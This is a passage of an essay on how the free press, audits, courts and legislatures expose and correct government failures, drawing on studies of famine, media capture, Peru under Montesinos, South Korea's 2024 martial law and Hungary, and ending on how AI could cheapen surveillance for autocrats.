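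The World Peace Foundation's *Democracy's Famine Prevention Record in Post-Colonial Africa* counts 22 famines, of which 13 happened in closed autocracies, eight in electoral autocracies, one in an electoral democracy and none in liberal democracies. Democracies have been rare in Africa, though, so chance could explain why so few famines happened in them. If democracies made up 15% of all the years that African countries have been independent, we would expect about three of the 22 famines to happen in them by chance alone, and the probability of one or none would be about 14%. Seventeen of the 22 also happened during armed conflicts. Peace may make both democracy and a steady food supply easier to maintain, which would produce the same pattern even if the press did nothing to prevent famine.

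The one case in an electoral democracy was in north-eastern Nigeria in 2016, where the armed group Boko Haram destroyed food systems and the military controlled journalists' access. Sen's critics cite other cases. *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention* (Myhrvold-Hanssen, 2003) cites the Indian state of Bihar in 1966–67. *The Malawi 2002 Famine* (Rubin, 2008) examines Malawi, where international observers had judged the 1999 election substantially free and fair, and where more than 20 newspapers had appeared after 1994. Floods in early 2001 cut the country's maize harvest by about 30%. Estimates of the deaths that followed range from a few hundred to 85,000, and the higher figures come from local surveys scaled up to the whole country. Rubin concludes that the famine killed thousands.

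Malawi is a stronger counterexample to claims about elections than to claims about independent channels of information, because the government controlled the only nationwide radio stations and 43% of people surveyed in 2000 said they never got news from newspapers. But lack of information was probably not the main problem. Rubin finds that food security ranked high on the political agenda, and blames worsening relations between a weak government and the foreign donors it depended on. A government that knows about a disaster and fears the voters may still lack the means to respond.

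Some governments have the means to prevent famine deaths but choose not to use them. Plümper and Neumayer (2007) argue in *Famine mortality, rational political inactivity, and international food aid* that a government seeking only to maximise its political support can rationally let a famine kill. This is plausible if the starving are few, live far from the capital and would not decide an election.

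Sen's claim is plausible as a tendency but hard to defend as a law without exceptions, because excluding some counterexamples depends on the definitions of "substantial" and "relatively free". Sen also calls famine in many ways the easiest case to analyse. A famine produces shocking pictures, and it has an obvious person to blame and a known remedy. Bad schools also do lasting damage, but they seldom make front-page news.

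### Relief, audits and local coverage

Comparisons within one country avoid some of these difficulties. Besley and Burgess followed 16 Indian states from 1958 to 1992, allowing for fixed differences between the states and for year-to-year changes that affected them all. They measured how much each state increased public food distribution when harvests fell, and relief spending when floods damaged crops. A 10% fall in food production brought a 1% rise in food distribution where newspaper circulation per person was at the median, and a 2.28% rise where it was at the 75th percentile. A state's income made no measurable difference to how much food or relief it provided.

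Newspaper circulation might simply reflect education or civic organisation, which could put pressure on governments without journalists. Besley and Burgess have a good partial answer to this objection. The effect came from newspapers in regional languages, which were more likely to cover local events and which poor people were more likely to be able to read. English and Hindi papers had no detectable effect, although a general rise in education should have increased their circulation too. Besley and Burgess also used patterns of newspaper ownership to isolate differences in circulation that relief policy had not caused. That test is less convincing, because a state where political parties own many of the newspapers may also be governed differently.

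A Brazilian audit program came closer to an experiment. In 2003 the federal government began choosing municipalities by public lottery and auditing how they had spent federal money. Ten to fifteen auditors spent about ten days in each place, and the government published their findings and sent them to the media. In one town they found that the municipality had paid R$5 million for a road that should have cost about R$1 million. The contractor had given the mayor an apartment. Ferraz and Finan (2008), in *Exposing Corrupt Politicians*, compared mayors audited before the October 2004 elections with mayors audited afterwards whose reports listed the same number of corrupt practices. The lottery decided which mayors were audited first, so the two groups should have differed only in what voters knew. The sample contained 373 municipalities with first-term mayors who could run again.

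On average, an audit before the election made no significant difference. The effect depended on what the auditors found:

- With two violations, the mayor's chance of re-election fell by 7 percentage points, or 17%.
- With three violations, it fell by almost 14 points.
- With two violations and one local radio station, it fell by 11 points.
- With no violations and a local radio station, it rose by 17 points.

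Voters seem to have assumed that their mayors were somewhat corrupt, and to have punished only those who turned out to be worse than expected. This pattern doesn't show up in a simple average, because honest mayors gained support while corrupt ones lost it. The lottery did not determine which towns had radio stations, so those towns could differ from others in ways that explain part of the radio result. Ferraz and Finan found that the result held when they controlled for education, urbanisation, political competition and other media.

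This case also shows how monitoring differs from pooling. The radio stations were all repeating the federal auditors, so they would have been nearly useless as a Condorcet jury. They still helped voters because the auditors did careful work and did not answer to the mayors.

*Press Coverage and Political Accountability* (Snyder and Strömberg, 2010) uses the haphazard match between newspaper markets and congressional districts in the United States. Newspaper markets grow up around cities, while politicians draw districts for other reasons. Newspapers write more about a member of Congress when more of their readers live in that member's district. Snyder and Strömberg call the match *congruence* and calculate it for each county by multiplying each newspaper's share of local sales by the share of its readers who live in the district, then adding the results. If a paper with 80% of a county's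 sales has 90% of its readers in the district, and its only rival has 10% of its readers there, congruence is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. If the two papers' sales were swapped, it would be 0.26.

In a 2008 working paper, Snyder and Strömberg traced the effects of newspaper coverage through to public spending. Going from the lowest to the highest congruence between newspaper markets and congressional districts raised the probability that a voter could name a House candidate by about 28 percentage points, roughly as much as going from a grade-school education to some college. It made no difference to whether people could name a senator, which suggests that high-congruence areas did not just have more people interested in politics. With a perfect match rather than no match, representatives testified at about 1.5 more congressional hearings in each two-year term, and the gap between Democrats'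 and Republicans' voting records was about a quarter smaller. Television markets that matched the district did not improve voters' ability to name the candidates.

The evidence for the last link is the weakest. Federal spending per person was about 10% higher in counties with perfect congruence than in counties with none. But when Snyder and Strömberg used only changes in district boundaries, the estimate shrank to between 3% and 5% and became statistically weak. Extra federal money for one district also isn't a corrected error, since taxpayers elsewhere have to pay for it. The study is better evidence that coverage makes representatives work for the people who read about them than that it improves government decisions.

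*Press Coverage and Accountability in State Legislatures* (Myers, 2025) extended the method to 98 US state legislative chambers from 2000 to 2022. Only 10% of survey respondents could name their state representative, and a one-standard-deviation increase in congruence raised that share by 2.9 percentage points. Where coverage was better, legislators missed 8% fewer votes and sponsored about two more bills, and voters rewarded moderate candidates more. Incumbents also gained an extra percentage point of electoral advantage, possibly because voters rewarded better work or simply recognized their names.

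These results bear on the long decline of local newspapers in the United States. In a 2010 University of Chicago news release, Snyder and Strömberg warned that as local papers disappear, the remaining ones cover larger areas, so congruence falls and each politician gets less attention. Myers reaches a similar conclusion and adds that weaker coverage may have contributed to polarisation in state legislatures. But Myers compared districts with more and less coverage and did not follow communities after a paper closed, so the size of the damage from closures is an extrapolation. The effects on legislators' behaviour are also modest. Legislators with no reporters covering them would probably be somewhat lazier and more partisan, but these results give no reason to think that the legislature would stop functioning.

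### Field trials that changed no votes

*Voter information campaigns and political accountability* (Dunning, Grossman and colleagues, 2019) reports on Metaketa, a set of coordinated field trials that tested whether giving information directly to voters changes how they vote. Seven research teams agreed in advance on what to measure and how to analyse it, and committed to publishing the results whatever they were. Six of the trials went ahead, in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso, Mexico and Uganda, which had two. The seventh, in India, ran into practical difficulties.

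In each trial, within two months of an election, the teams gave randomly chosen voters accurate, nonpartisan information about a politician's performance, reaching each voter privately by leaflet, text message or video. Most of the teams had already asked voters what they believed, so they could tell whether the information would be good or bad news. Across the trials, voters' beliefs about politicians had almost no relation to how those politicians had actually performed, with a correlation of only 0.05.

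The information had no detectable effect on average. Good news changed support for the incumbent by +0.62 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.95 to 3.19), and bad news changed it by +0.36 points (−2.80 to 3.51). Dunning and colleagues then ran 18,886 versions of the analysis to see whether the result depended on their choices, and found a significant effect on votes in fewer than 1% of them. The information also did not change what voters thought of politicians' honesty or effort, so the process had already failed before people voted.

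This evidence is strong, and in some respects stronger than the evidence from studies that found effects, because the teams assigned the information at random in several countries and could not discard disappointing results. It counts heavily against the belief that a charity can improve a government by handing out fact sheets, but it does not rule out small effects, because the trials could reliably detect only changes of about five percentage points or more in the vote.

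### Why the findings differ

The findings conflict partly because Ferraz and Finan measured how often mayors won, while Dunning and colleagues measured how many people voted for the incumbent. Many two-way races would be close if mayors' vote shares clustered around 50% with a standard deviation of 10 points. Bad news that lowered every mayor's share by 2 points would then reduce the proportion who win by about 8 points. A 2-point loss is within the trials' confidence interval for bad news, so both studies could be right, though the trials give no positive evidence that the effect is that large.

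Who delivers the information may also matter. In Metaketa's Brazilian trial, voters learned from a leaflet, delivered once by a stranger, whether an auditor had rejected their mayor's accounts. The federal audits gave voters much the same information. In the case of the audits, though, Ferraz and Finan describe radio presenters who took listeners' calls about corruption and became important local figures, and opposition candidates who campaigned on the reports. In the town of Viçosa, a challenger showed the findings on a large screen in the centre and beat the mayor by 200 votes. Trust in the messenger is probably not the whole explanation, since Dunning and colleagues found no sign that the information had more effect on people who considered its source credible.

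People who hear a broadcast also learn that their neighbours have heard the same thing. A voter who privately learns that the mayor is a thief may still expect everyone else to support him, and see little point in backing a challenger who can't win. If the whole town has heard the report, voting against the mayor looks more worthwhile, and a serious challenger has more reason to run. Three of the Metaketa teams tested this by also giving the information to voters in public. They found a large effect for good news, most of which came from one trial, and no effect for bad news. The idea remains promising, but these results support it only weakly, particularly because bad news is what exposes abuse.

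Finally, officials may react before voters do. The Indian states distributed more food and the American representatives attended more hearings while in office, possibly to avoid bad coverage that then never appeared. The Metaketa leaflets described what politicians had already done, so they could test whether information changes votes, but not whether politicians behave better when they expect exposure. If politicians do behave better, those who receive the most coverage will have the least to hide, and reports about them will give voters little reason to change their vote.

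Officials also have to worry about people other than voters. Brazil's auditors sent their reports to prosecutors and municipal councils as well as to the media, and a mayor facing an investigation may lose allies and donors even if the public pays no attention. Officials would gradually stop fearing voters who never punished anyone, but a report that shifts two votes in a hundred would be enough to worry a politician in a close race.

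## How checks keep a government from closing the channels that expose it

A politician who fears losing votes over a news report can either behave better or suppress the report. Suppressing it is often easier, because people in government control licences, police and budgets. The people with the most reason to disable a means of correction are therefore often the ones best able to do it. The press will not survive just because it is useful to everyone else. It will survive only if officials would lose more than they gain by silencing it, or if somebody can stop an official who tries.

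### The price of silence

*Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand* (Besley and Prat, 2006) models how a government could buy the media's silence without formal censorship. In the model, a bad incumbent is running for re-election and every news outlet has proof of what the incumbent did. If even one outlet publishes, all voters find out and the incumbent loses, so the incumbent has to buy every outlet's silence.

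To keep six outlets from publishing a story, the incumbent has to pay each one what it would earn as the only outlet with the story. The incumbent will pay only if every outlet is going to accept, so an outlet that receives an offer has to assume that the others will keep quiet. If it refused, it would have the story's whole audience to itself, rather than the sixth it would attract if all six published.

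Let *r* be the value to the incumbent of hiding the scandal, *a* what a sole publisher would earn from it, and *n* the number of outlets. Bribes also cost more than the owner receives, because the government has to disguise them as advertising contracts or favourable laws, and risks prosecution. If delivering one unit costs the incumbent *τ* units, then buying everyone costs *nτa*, and the incumbent can afford it only if

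*n* ≤ *r*/(*τa*)

Suppose hiding a scandal is worth 100 to the government, and an outlet would earn 10 by being the only one to publish it. The government must then offer each outlet 10 to stay silent, and it has to spend 15 to deliver that 10. Silencing six outlets would cost 90, which is worth paying. Silencing seven would cost 105, so the government would not bribe any of them, even if none of the owners were brave or honest.

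How much the incumbent has to pay depends on the number of independent sellers. If one person owns all seven outlets, the incumbent has to pay only 15, since that owner can sell the scoop only once. Besley and Prat consider payments, but the same reasoning applies to threats. If a single agency can take away a licence worth more than 10 from any outlet that publishes, each outlet will keep quiet without being paid, however many outlets there are.

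Poor outlets are also cheaper to silence. If advertisers leave and the story is worth only 5 to a sole publisher, the price of silence falls to 7.5 per outlet, and the incumbent can afford to silence thirteen outlets. The decline of newspaper advertising could therefore make the surviving papers easier to buy off, as well as leaving fewer of them.

Besley and Prat also let new outlets enter the market, which shows how counting outlets can mislead. With the numbers above, if each outlet costs 1 to run and the press finds proof half the time, an honest market has expected earnings of 5 to share, enough for five outlets. The incumbent can afford to buy all five. But each bought outlet expects to earn 5 by itself, so a sixth opens to collect bribes, and the captured market has more outlets than an honest one could support. If running an outlet cost only 0.6, an honest market could support eight,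 more than the incumbent could afford to buy.

A lack of scandals is hard to interpret. Besley and Prat show that it can mean politicians are behaving because the press is independent, or that the press is too compliant to report what they do.

Besley and Prat's evidence from 88 countries is consistent with their model but doesn't prove it. In countries where state-owned papers held at least 30% of the market among leading newspapers, the head of government had been in office for 12.4 years on average, compared with 5.2 years elsewhere. Where the top five newspapers had over three-quarters of the market, the average was 10.8 years, compared with 5.3 elsewhere. Besley and Prat warn against reading this as cause and effect. Leaders who stay in office longer also have more time to acquire newspapers.

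### What Montesinos paid

Peru in the 1990s had opposition parties, regular elections and private television. President Alberto Fujimori's intelligence chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, bribed people in all these institutions. He demanded receipts and secretly filmed many of the payments so he could threaten anyone who turned against him. In *How to Subvert Democracy*, McMillan and Zoido (2004) used these records, testimony and the findings of congressional investigations to work out what he paid between 1998 and 2000.

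| Recipients | Usual bribe per month | How many he needed | Total per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposition politicians | $5,000 to $20,000 | 10 of 69 in Congress | Under $300,000 |
| Judges | $5,000 to $10,000 | 3 of 5 on the Supreme Court | About $250,000, partly a guess |
| Television channels | About $500,000 to $1.5 million for the three largest bribes | Every widely watched channel | Over $3 million |

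The third column accounts for much of the difference in prices. Fujimori's party had 51 of the 120 seats in Congress, so Montesinos needed ten more for a majority. He paid twelve members to switch parties and five others to stay in their parties and inform on their colleagues. If one asked for too much, he could try another. He could not do this with television, because any large channel he failed to buy could have done great damage alone. Besley and Prat's model predicts that channels would have this bargaining power. Television owners were also richer than judges, but McMillan and Zoido doubt that this fully explains the prices, because the channels were deep in debt.

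McMillan and Zoido conclude that television was the strongest check on the government. The bribe prices are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because a price reflects scarcity as well as importance. Water, for example, is essential but cheap. Judges were cheap to bribe partly because the government had already weakened them. A 1995 reform let it appoint provisional judges whom it could dismiss, and by 1997 they made up 73% of the judiciary.

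The judges were also essential to controlling television. In 1997 Channel 2 reported that intelligence agents had been tortured for talking to the press, and that Montesinos's income far exceeded his salary. The government stripped the channel's main owner, Baruch Ivcher, of his Peruvian citizenship. The law barred foreigners from owning television channels, and a compliant judge gave control to minority shareholders who sided with Montesinos. Ivcher later said he had turned down a $19 million bribe.

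The one television channel Montesinos did not buy was Channel N, a cable news station with only tens of thousands of subscribers. It belonged to *El Comercio*, a financially healthy newspaper whose owners may have valued its reputation too highly to sell. Montesinos said he did not care about a paper that printed 80,000 copies.

In September 2000 two opposition congressmen obtained a video of Montesinos paying another congressman $15,000 to change sides. Montesinos ordered the television owners to play it down, but Channel N showed it repeatedly, and activists put up large screens in the streets for people without cable. The big channels then began to show it too. By then their silence would have done little to help Montesinos, because the story was already out. Fujimori fled to Japan and resigned by fax.

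In Besley and Prat's model, a single honest outlet informs everyone at once, but Channel N needed the activists and then its larger rivals to spread the story. The exposure also came at a bad time for Fujimori, because the economy was weak and he had just won a third term in an election widely regarded as rigged. McMillan and Zoido contrast Peru with Ukraine, where someone secretly recorded President Leonid Kuchma ordering officials to harass opponents and manipulate votes. The transcripts came out in 2000 and thousands of people protested, but Kuchma stayed in office.

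### Why each kind of accountability needs the others

Peru shows how three kinds of accountability depend on one another: vertical (to voters), horizontal (to other state bodies) and diagonal (to media and civil society). Ivcher needed an independent judge to keep his channel. Voters needed the channel to learn about the government, and the opposition needed it to reach voters. When one presidential candidate held a press conference, no major channel broadcast it, and Montesinos said it "never existed". Judges on the elections board let Fujimori run for a third term despite a constitutional limit, and honest judges who objected had no way to reach the public.

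McMillan and Zoido argue that the media still have a special place in this system, because citizens have to know about an abuse, and know that others know, before they can act together. Controlling television helps a ruler even if the courts remain independent, while a ruler who controls only the courts may lose everything once the public finds out. This is plausible for bribery, which depends on secrecy, but less so for abuses a government commits openly, where everyone knows what has happened and the question is who can stop it.

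### Six hours of martial law in South Korea

South Korea's president Yoon Suk Yeol openly tried to abuse his power when he declared martial law on television at about 10:30 p.m. on 3 December 2024. The decree banned political activity, including the National Assembly's, and put all media under military control. Yoon sent soldiers to the Assembly and the election commission. Prosecutors later said he had also told his interior minister to cut off electricity and water to several news organisations critical of his government.

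The constitution obliges a president to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly demands it. Broadcasters stayed on the air, politicians streamed video from their phones, and crowds gathered outside the building. Some members climbed the fence to get past the police. At about one in the morning, 190 of the 300 members were inside, and all voted to end martial law. Soldiers had helped make the vote possible by being slow to carry out their orders. Yoon agreed to lift martial law at about half past four.

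Removing Yoon took four more months. Impeachment needed 200 votes, and the opposition had 192. The first attempt failed on 7 December, when nearly all of his party boycotted the vote. After a week of huge demonstrations, a second attempt passed with 204 votes, which suspended him from office. On 4 April 2025 the Constitutional Court removed him by eight votes to none, and in June voters elected the opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, to replace him.

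All three kinds of accountability contributed. Voters had given the opposition its majority in the Assembly in April 2024. Journalists and protesters showed everyone what was happening, and probably helped change the minds of some members of Yoon's party. The Assembly and the court had the legal power to end it. If Yoon's party had held the majority that night, the 151 votes needed would have been much harder to find, and a free press could have done little more than report what happened.

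### Hungary's slower route

Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won 53% of the vote in Hungary's 2010 election and more than two-thirds of the seats, enough to rewrite the constitution without other parties' votes. It created a media regulator whose members all owed their places to Fidesz, and it enlarged the Constitutional Court and filled the new seats. It also lowered the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62, which removed many senior judges.

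The government then gave state advertising to friendly outlets, and businessmen close to Fidesz bought up others. In 2018 the owners of more than 400 pro-government outlets donated them to a single foundation, and the government exempted the merger from competition review. In 2021 the regulator forced Klubrádió, a critical radio station, off the air by refusing to renew its licence. Hungarians could still choose among hundreds of titles, but in Besley and Prat's model most of these would count as having one owner. Taxpayers largely funded the payments that kept the outlets friendly.

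Unlike Yoon, who broke a rule that the Assembly and the court could enforce against him, Orbán's majority changed the rules first, so most of what followed was legal, and no single step was alarming enough to set off mass protests across the whole country. Orbán's party, Fidesz, also controlled the parliament that should have restrained the government. It kept about two-thirds of the seats in 2014, 2018 and 2022, though it won only 45% of the vote in 2014. Nord and colleagues record a larger fall in liberal democracy in Hungary since 2009 than in any other country whose current decline followed a period of stability.

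Some independent channels remained. In February 2024 the news site 444 revealed that Hungary's president had pardoned a man convicted of helping to cover up the sexual abuse of children. The president resigned within days. Péter Magyar, a Fidesz insider until then, attacked the government in an interview on the YouTube channel Partizán. The interview drew more than two million views in a country of fewer than ten million people. Magyar took over a small party called Tisza and toured towns and villages that opposition politicians had neglected. On 12 April 2026 Tisza defeated Fidesz and won more than two-thirds of the seats, and Orbán conceded that night.

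The result shows that a government can control most of a country's media and still lose power in an election. Voters knew about prices and the state of their hospitals from their own experience, and those who wanted news from other sources could find it online. This lends some support to Przeworski's minimalist view of democracy, since Hungarians could remove their government even while V-Dem classified the country as an autocracy.

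But media capture may still have helped Fidesz, which was in power for sixteen years and might have lost sooner if the opposition had had an equal hearing. Tisza also benefited from an electoral system, largely designed by Fidesz, that gives the largest party a far larger share of seats than of votes. The outcome also depended on conditions that Fidesz had left in place: the strongest challenger was free to stand, and officials counted the votes honestly enough for him to win. Where a government bars or imprisons such challengers, as Russia's does, voters unhappy about prices and hospitals have no comparable way to remove it.

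### Which freedoms weaken first

Attacks on free expression, which Nord and colleagues think often come first, are now widespread. Of the 44 countries that were becoming more autocratic in 2025, 32 had increased media censorship. Repression of civil society had worsened in 30, up from 22 of 45 a year earlier. Elections had become less free and fair in 20. Freedom House, which uses separate ratings, reports in *After 20 Years of Global Decline, These Basic Freedoms Have Been Hit* (2026) that media freedom, personal expression and due process have declined most over two decades.

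These figures show what declines in the most countries, not what declines first. *How Autocratization Unfolds* (Sato, Lundstedt and colleagues, 2025) studied the order directly, using 31 indicators and 63 episodes of democratic decline since 1900. Horizontal accountability generally weakened first, then diagonal, then vertical. In recent decades, diagonal accountability has tended to decline later than it used to. These findings fit both Peru, where Fujimori weakened the judges before Montesinos bought the television channels, and Hungary, where the governing party had a supermajority before most of the media takeovers.

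Sato and colleagues found much the same sequence in democracies that survived as in those that broke down, so the sequence can't be used to predict how an episode will end.

### How often countries recover

*U-Turns* (2025), a V-Dem Institute policy brief by Marina Nord and Staffan Lindberg, counts 99 episodes between 1900 and 2023 in which a democracy substantially declined. Democracy broke down in roughly 80% of them, but in 46% of the 99 episodes it broke down and then recovered, which Nord and Lindberg call a U-turn. Since 1994, countries have recovered from 54% of breakdowns. Nord (2025) also includes declines that began under autocracy, and finds that 102 of 198 were reversed.

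The 80% figure is best read as the risk to a democracy that has already declined considerably. It exaggerates the danger for a country that has only begun to decline, because V-Dem counts small declines as an "episode" only if they add up to more than 0.1 on the electoral index. If a court or an election stops a decline at 0.05, the data leave it out.

Democracies usually recover only if they start early. Nord and Lindberg find that in the successful cases, countries halted the decline after about five years on average. With the possible exception of Bolivia, no democracy that broke down had returned to its earlier level after a decline lasting more than a decade. The brief credits independent courts, fair elections, mass protest and united oppositions. It also says that legislatures can do very little once a decline has begun. That is reasonable where the ruling party controls the legislature,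 as in Hungary, but it clearly does not describe South Korea.

Researchers disagree about whether the recoveries last. In *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025) examined countries that had gone from democracy to autocracy and back since 1994, and found that almost all of them failed to sustain the recovery. They blame the lasting effects of authoritarian rule and the temptation for new governments to keep the powers they inherit. Zambia, for example, slipped back into electoral autocracy in 2025, although Nord and colleagues still count it among the current U-turns. The two findings are compatible, since Nord and colleagues count how often countries recover, whether or not the recovery lasts.

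Hungary will be a hard test for both. Its decline lasted far longer than a decade, and Tisza has the same kind of supermajority that let Fidesz dismantle the system. Tisza can use it to restore independent courts and regulators, or to fill them with its own supporters. The other parties don't have enough votes in parliament to stop it from filling them with supporters.

Estimates of democracy's decline worldwide also depend on what they count. Kaufman (2025) cites research finding that the proportion of countries that are democracies remains close to its all-time high, even though the share of liberal democracies fell from 24% to 19% after 2010. Kaufman adds that such figures omit the many cases of backsliding that stop short of collapse. In those cases, a country still holds competitive elections but has fewer ways to find and stop abuses between them.

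### When checks block the correction

Checks can also prevent a country from correcting its mistakes. If five separate bodies must approve a reform, and each would approve a good one 80% of the time, only about a third of good reforms will pass (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Repealing a bad law is just as hard. Britain could abolish the poll tax quickly because a government with a majority in one chamber needed almost no other approval.

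Checks that let a minority block change benefit people who like things as they are, and those people are often powerful. In 1922 the US House of Representatives passed a bill against lynching. Southern senators filibustered it, and Congress did not make lynching a federal crime until 2022. In 1895 the Supreme Court struck down a federal income tax that fell mainly on the rich, and it took a constitutional amendment, eighteen years later, to allow one. By Deutsch's definition, a minority with a veto has power because it can refuse to learn while others suffer the consequences.

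Gridlock can even endanger the checks themselves. Yoon justified martial law by complaining that the opposition kept impeaching his officials and cutting his budget. Fujimori closed Congress in 1992 after accusing it of obstruction, and most Peruvians approved. People who have watched a legislature obstruct the government for years may not defend it when a president sends in soldiers.

This is a good reason to limit vetoes over ordinary policy, but a much weaker reason to limit checks that keep correction possible. A government can be free to set policy on taxes, schools and railways without being able to postpone an election, choose the judge in its own case or take away a broadcaster's licence. Auditors and journalists can only report what they find, so they don't block anything. Countries with a strong cabinet, a single powerful chamber and a free press can change policy quickly, and their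 voters know whom to blame, as Popper wanted.

It can be hard to tell whether a government is attacking a check on its power or regulating it legitimately. A media owner can call any tax or competition rule an attack on the free press, sometimes rightly. Judges appointed by a former ruling party can block its successor in the name of independence. Besley and Prat's model helps with the media case. In the model, protection from capture depends on having many separate owners whose other businesses do not need government favours. A law that stops one magnate from buying every television channel restricts private wealth, but it also makes the press harder for a government to silence. An owner's objection to such a law deserves more weight if the regulator deciding who may buy answers to the government.

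## Why rulers who silence critics lose information, and whether AI restores it

A ruler who silences critics also loses what they would have reported. The 1937 Soviet census counted millions fewer people than Stalin's public claims implied, partly because so many had died in the famine of 1932–33. The government executed the officials in charge, so when it held another census in 1939, nobody in the statistical office had any reason to report bad news.

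The more people fear a ruler, the less the ruler can learn from what they say, because supporters and enemies offer the same praise. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called this the dictator's dilemma in *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998). A free press would help the ruler tell supporters from enemies, but rivals could read it too.

Citizens hide their opinions for the same reason that officials hide their failures. The economist Timur Kuran called this *preference falsification*, which means publicly claiming to want something other than what one privately wants. He used it to explain why the revolutions of 1989 surprised governments, foreign experts and even many of the people who took part. Suppose that each of ten citizens will join a protest once a certain number of others have joined, and these numbers are 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The first person protests alone and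 nobody follows. If one of the two citizens waiting for two others becomes slightly angrier and will now follow just one, the numbers run from 0 to 9 without a gap, and all ten protest. The two societies look identical until the day of the protest, and to tell them apart a ruler would need to know very precisely how many others each person is waiting for.

### Why some dictators tolerate journalists

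Some autocrats allow a fairly free press. Georgy Egorov, Sergei Guriev and Konstantin Sonin explained why in *Why Resource-Poor Dictators Allow Freer Media* (2009). In their model, a dictator needs officials to run the country but can't see how well they work. Secret police could watch the officials, but the two groups might do better by colluding and reporting that all is well. Colluding with many competing journalists would be harder. A dictator who lets journalists write learns which officials to dismiss, and the rest work harder. But citizens read the same articles and may blame the dictator.

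In a stripped-down version, let *g* be what the dictator gains from better administration, *q* the extra risk of losing power that a free press brings, and *V* the value of holding power. The dictator tolerates the press if

*g* > *qV*

If *g* is 8, *q* is 5% and *V* is 100, the expected loss is 5, which is less than *g*, so the dictator leaves the press free. If the country then finds oil and *V* rises to 300, the expected loss rises to 15 and the dictator closes the newspapers. Oil also lowers *g*, because wells produce revenue even when officials are lazy. Using data on many countries over time, Egorov, Guriev and Sonin found, as they expected, that media were less free where there was more oil, especially in non-democracies. Another possible explanation is that oil money helps a government pay for silence, as in Besley and Prat's model of media capture.

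### Grain, growth figures and complaints

China's famine of 1959 to 1961 is the worst example of a government acting on bad information. The usual explanation is partly right: local officials invented huge harvests, and the state took grain based on those figures. But Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, calculate that after the state had taken its share of the 1959 harvest, the countryside still had about 2,329 calories per person per day, nearly three times the 804 they estimate people needed to stay alive. Millions starved because the food was in the wrong places. Unusually, death rates were higher in the regions that produced more food per person.

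Meng and colleagues trace this to the way the government set its quotas. It fixed in advance how much grain each region had to hand over, using past harvests. Verifying a harvest often took more than a year, so the figures were usually at least two years old. In a simplified version of their example, two regions each need 100 tons to feed themselves. Region A normally grows 250 tons and owes 106, while region B grows 170 and owes 29. Then both harvests fall by a fifth:

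| Region | Harvest after the fall | Fixed quota | Left to eat |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 106 | 94 |
| B | 136 | 29 | 107 |

The two regions together have just enough food, but people in the more fertile one go hungry. By one rough estimate, this mechanism explains 32% to 43% of the famine deaths. In Deutsch's terms, the government had a long lag, meaning it was slow to respond to new information.

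They don't measure how many people died because officials lied, but lying helps explain why the quotas were so rigid. Local leaders under-reported harvests to keep grain and over-reported them to please their superiors, and a fixed quota made both kinds of lie less useful. A government that could trust its officials could have adjusted the quotas after the harvest. *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, a 2011 article by James Kung and Shuo Chen in the American Political Science Review, attributed about 16% of the deaths to the political zeal of provincial leaders, but the journal's editors warned in 2023 that the article may contain errors.

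Poverty, as well as fear of the ruler, slowed the news. Many villages had no telephone, so any government would have heard late. But this government made the delay worse when it purged many of its statisticians in 1957, and when Mao cut the meetings of the small committee that decided on grain from twice a week to six times a year. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, warned of famine in July 1959, other leaders did not believe him. The systematic response began only in the summer of 1960, after most of the victims had died.

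In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, Martinez (2022) compares official growth figures with the brightness of countries at night, which satellites record and governments can't easily fake. The same increase in light goes with more reported growth in autocracies than in democracies. Martinez estimates that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%, so that true growth of 2% is reported as 2.7%. After twenty years at those rates, a country's reported economy would be about 15% larger than its real one. The data cover 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, according to a summary by the Becker Friedman Institute, and the gap is wider where governments have more reason to exaggerate or face fewer constraints. This pattern makes it less likely that the gap exists only because autocracies use light differently.

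The night lights are good evidence that autocracies publish false figures, but much weaker evidence that their rulers believe them. A ruler who deceives the public may keep accurate figures in private. Li Keqiang, later China's premier, reportedly told the American ambassador in 2007 that he judged his province's economy by its electricity use, rail freight and bank lending because the official output figures were unreliable.

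The closest look at information failing to reach superiors comes from leaked emails. Pan and Chen (2018), in *Concealing Corruption*, studied the propaganda department of a prefecture in south central China, one level below the province. Its staff collected online complaints from citizens and forwarded some of them to the provincial government. From January to November 2014 they recorded 1,412 distinct entries and sent 590 upwards. Whether they sent a complaint of wrongdoing depended on whom it accused:

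| Accused | Complaints | Sent to the province | Share sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prefecture's own government | 78 | 17 | 22% |
| Counties where its leaders had been born or had worked | 187 | 71 | 38% |
| Other counties | 136 | 68 | 50% |

The staff seldom lied. They forwarded genuine complaints about taxis and school safety and left out the ones that could hurt their bosses, which is harder to punish than forging a number. They were also much less likely to forward complaints that affected a whole group than complaints from a single household. Pan and Chen still found clear evidence that the prefecture protected itself after allowing for the possibility that staff were only filtering out unimportant or unreliable complaints. The evidence that it protected friendly counties is statistically weaker. The study also covers only one prefecture, and provincial leaders may have heard of the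 cases by telephone or from the police.

Most of the complaints stayed on public websites that the prefecture had no power to censor. Anyone in the provincial government with enough time could have read them.

### Watching people at lower cost

Software has that time. In a 2018 essay for *The Atlantic*, Harari suggested that AI could turn a dictatorship's old handicap, its overloaded centre, into an advantage, because AI can process enormous amounts of information in one place and often improves as it gets more. (Friedrich Hayek had earlier seen a related handicap in central planning.)

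Whether AI can make up for silenced critics depends on what the ruler is missing. AI might supply knowledge of who opposes the government, knowledge of which policies are failing, or a motive to correct those policies. A ruler can have any one of these without the others.

AI can probably help rulers most in finding out about dissent. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 staff and 190,000 informants towards the end, for a population of 16 million. Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, calculates that this was one employee or informant for every 60 inhabitants and argues that AI could do the same work on a larger scale at a fraction of the cost. A rough calculation supports this argument. If each of 16 million people writes or says 10,000 words a day within reach of a microphone or a server, and software can read a million words for a dollar, reading everything would cost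 about $58 million a year. Paying 90,000 officers $20,000 each would cost $1.8 billion, and they would still miss most of what people wrote or said.

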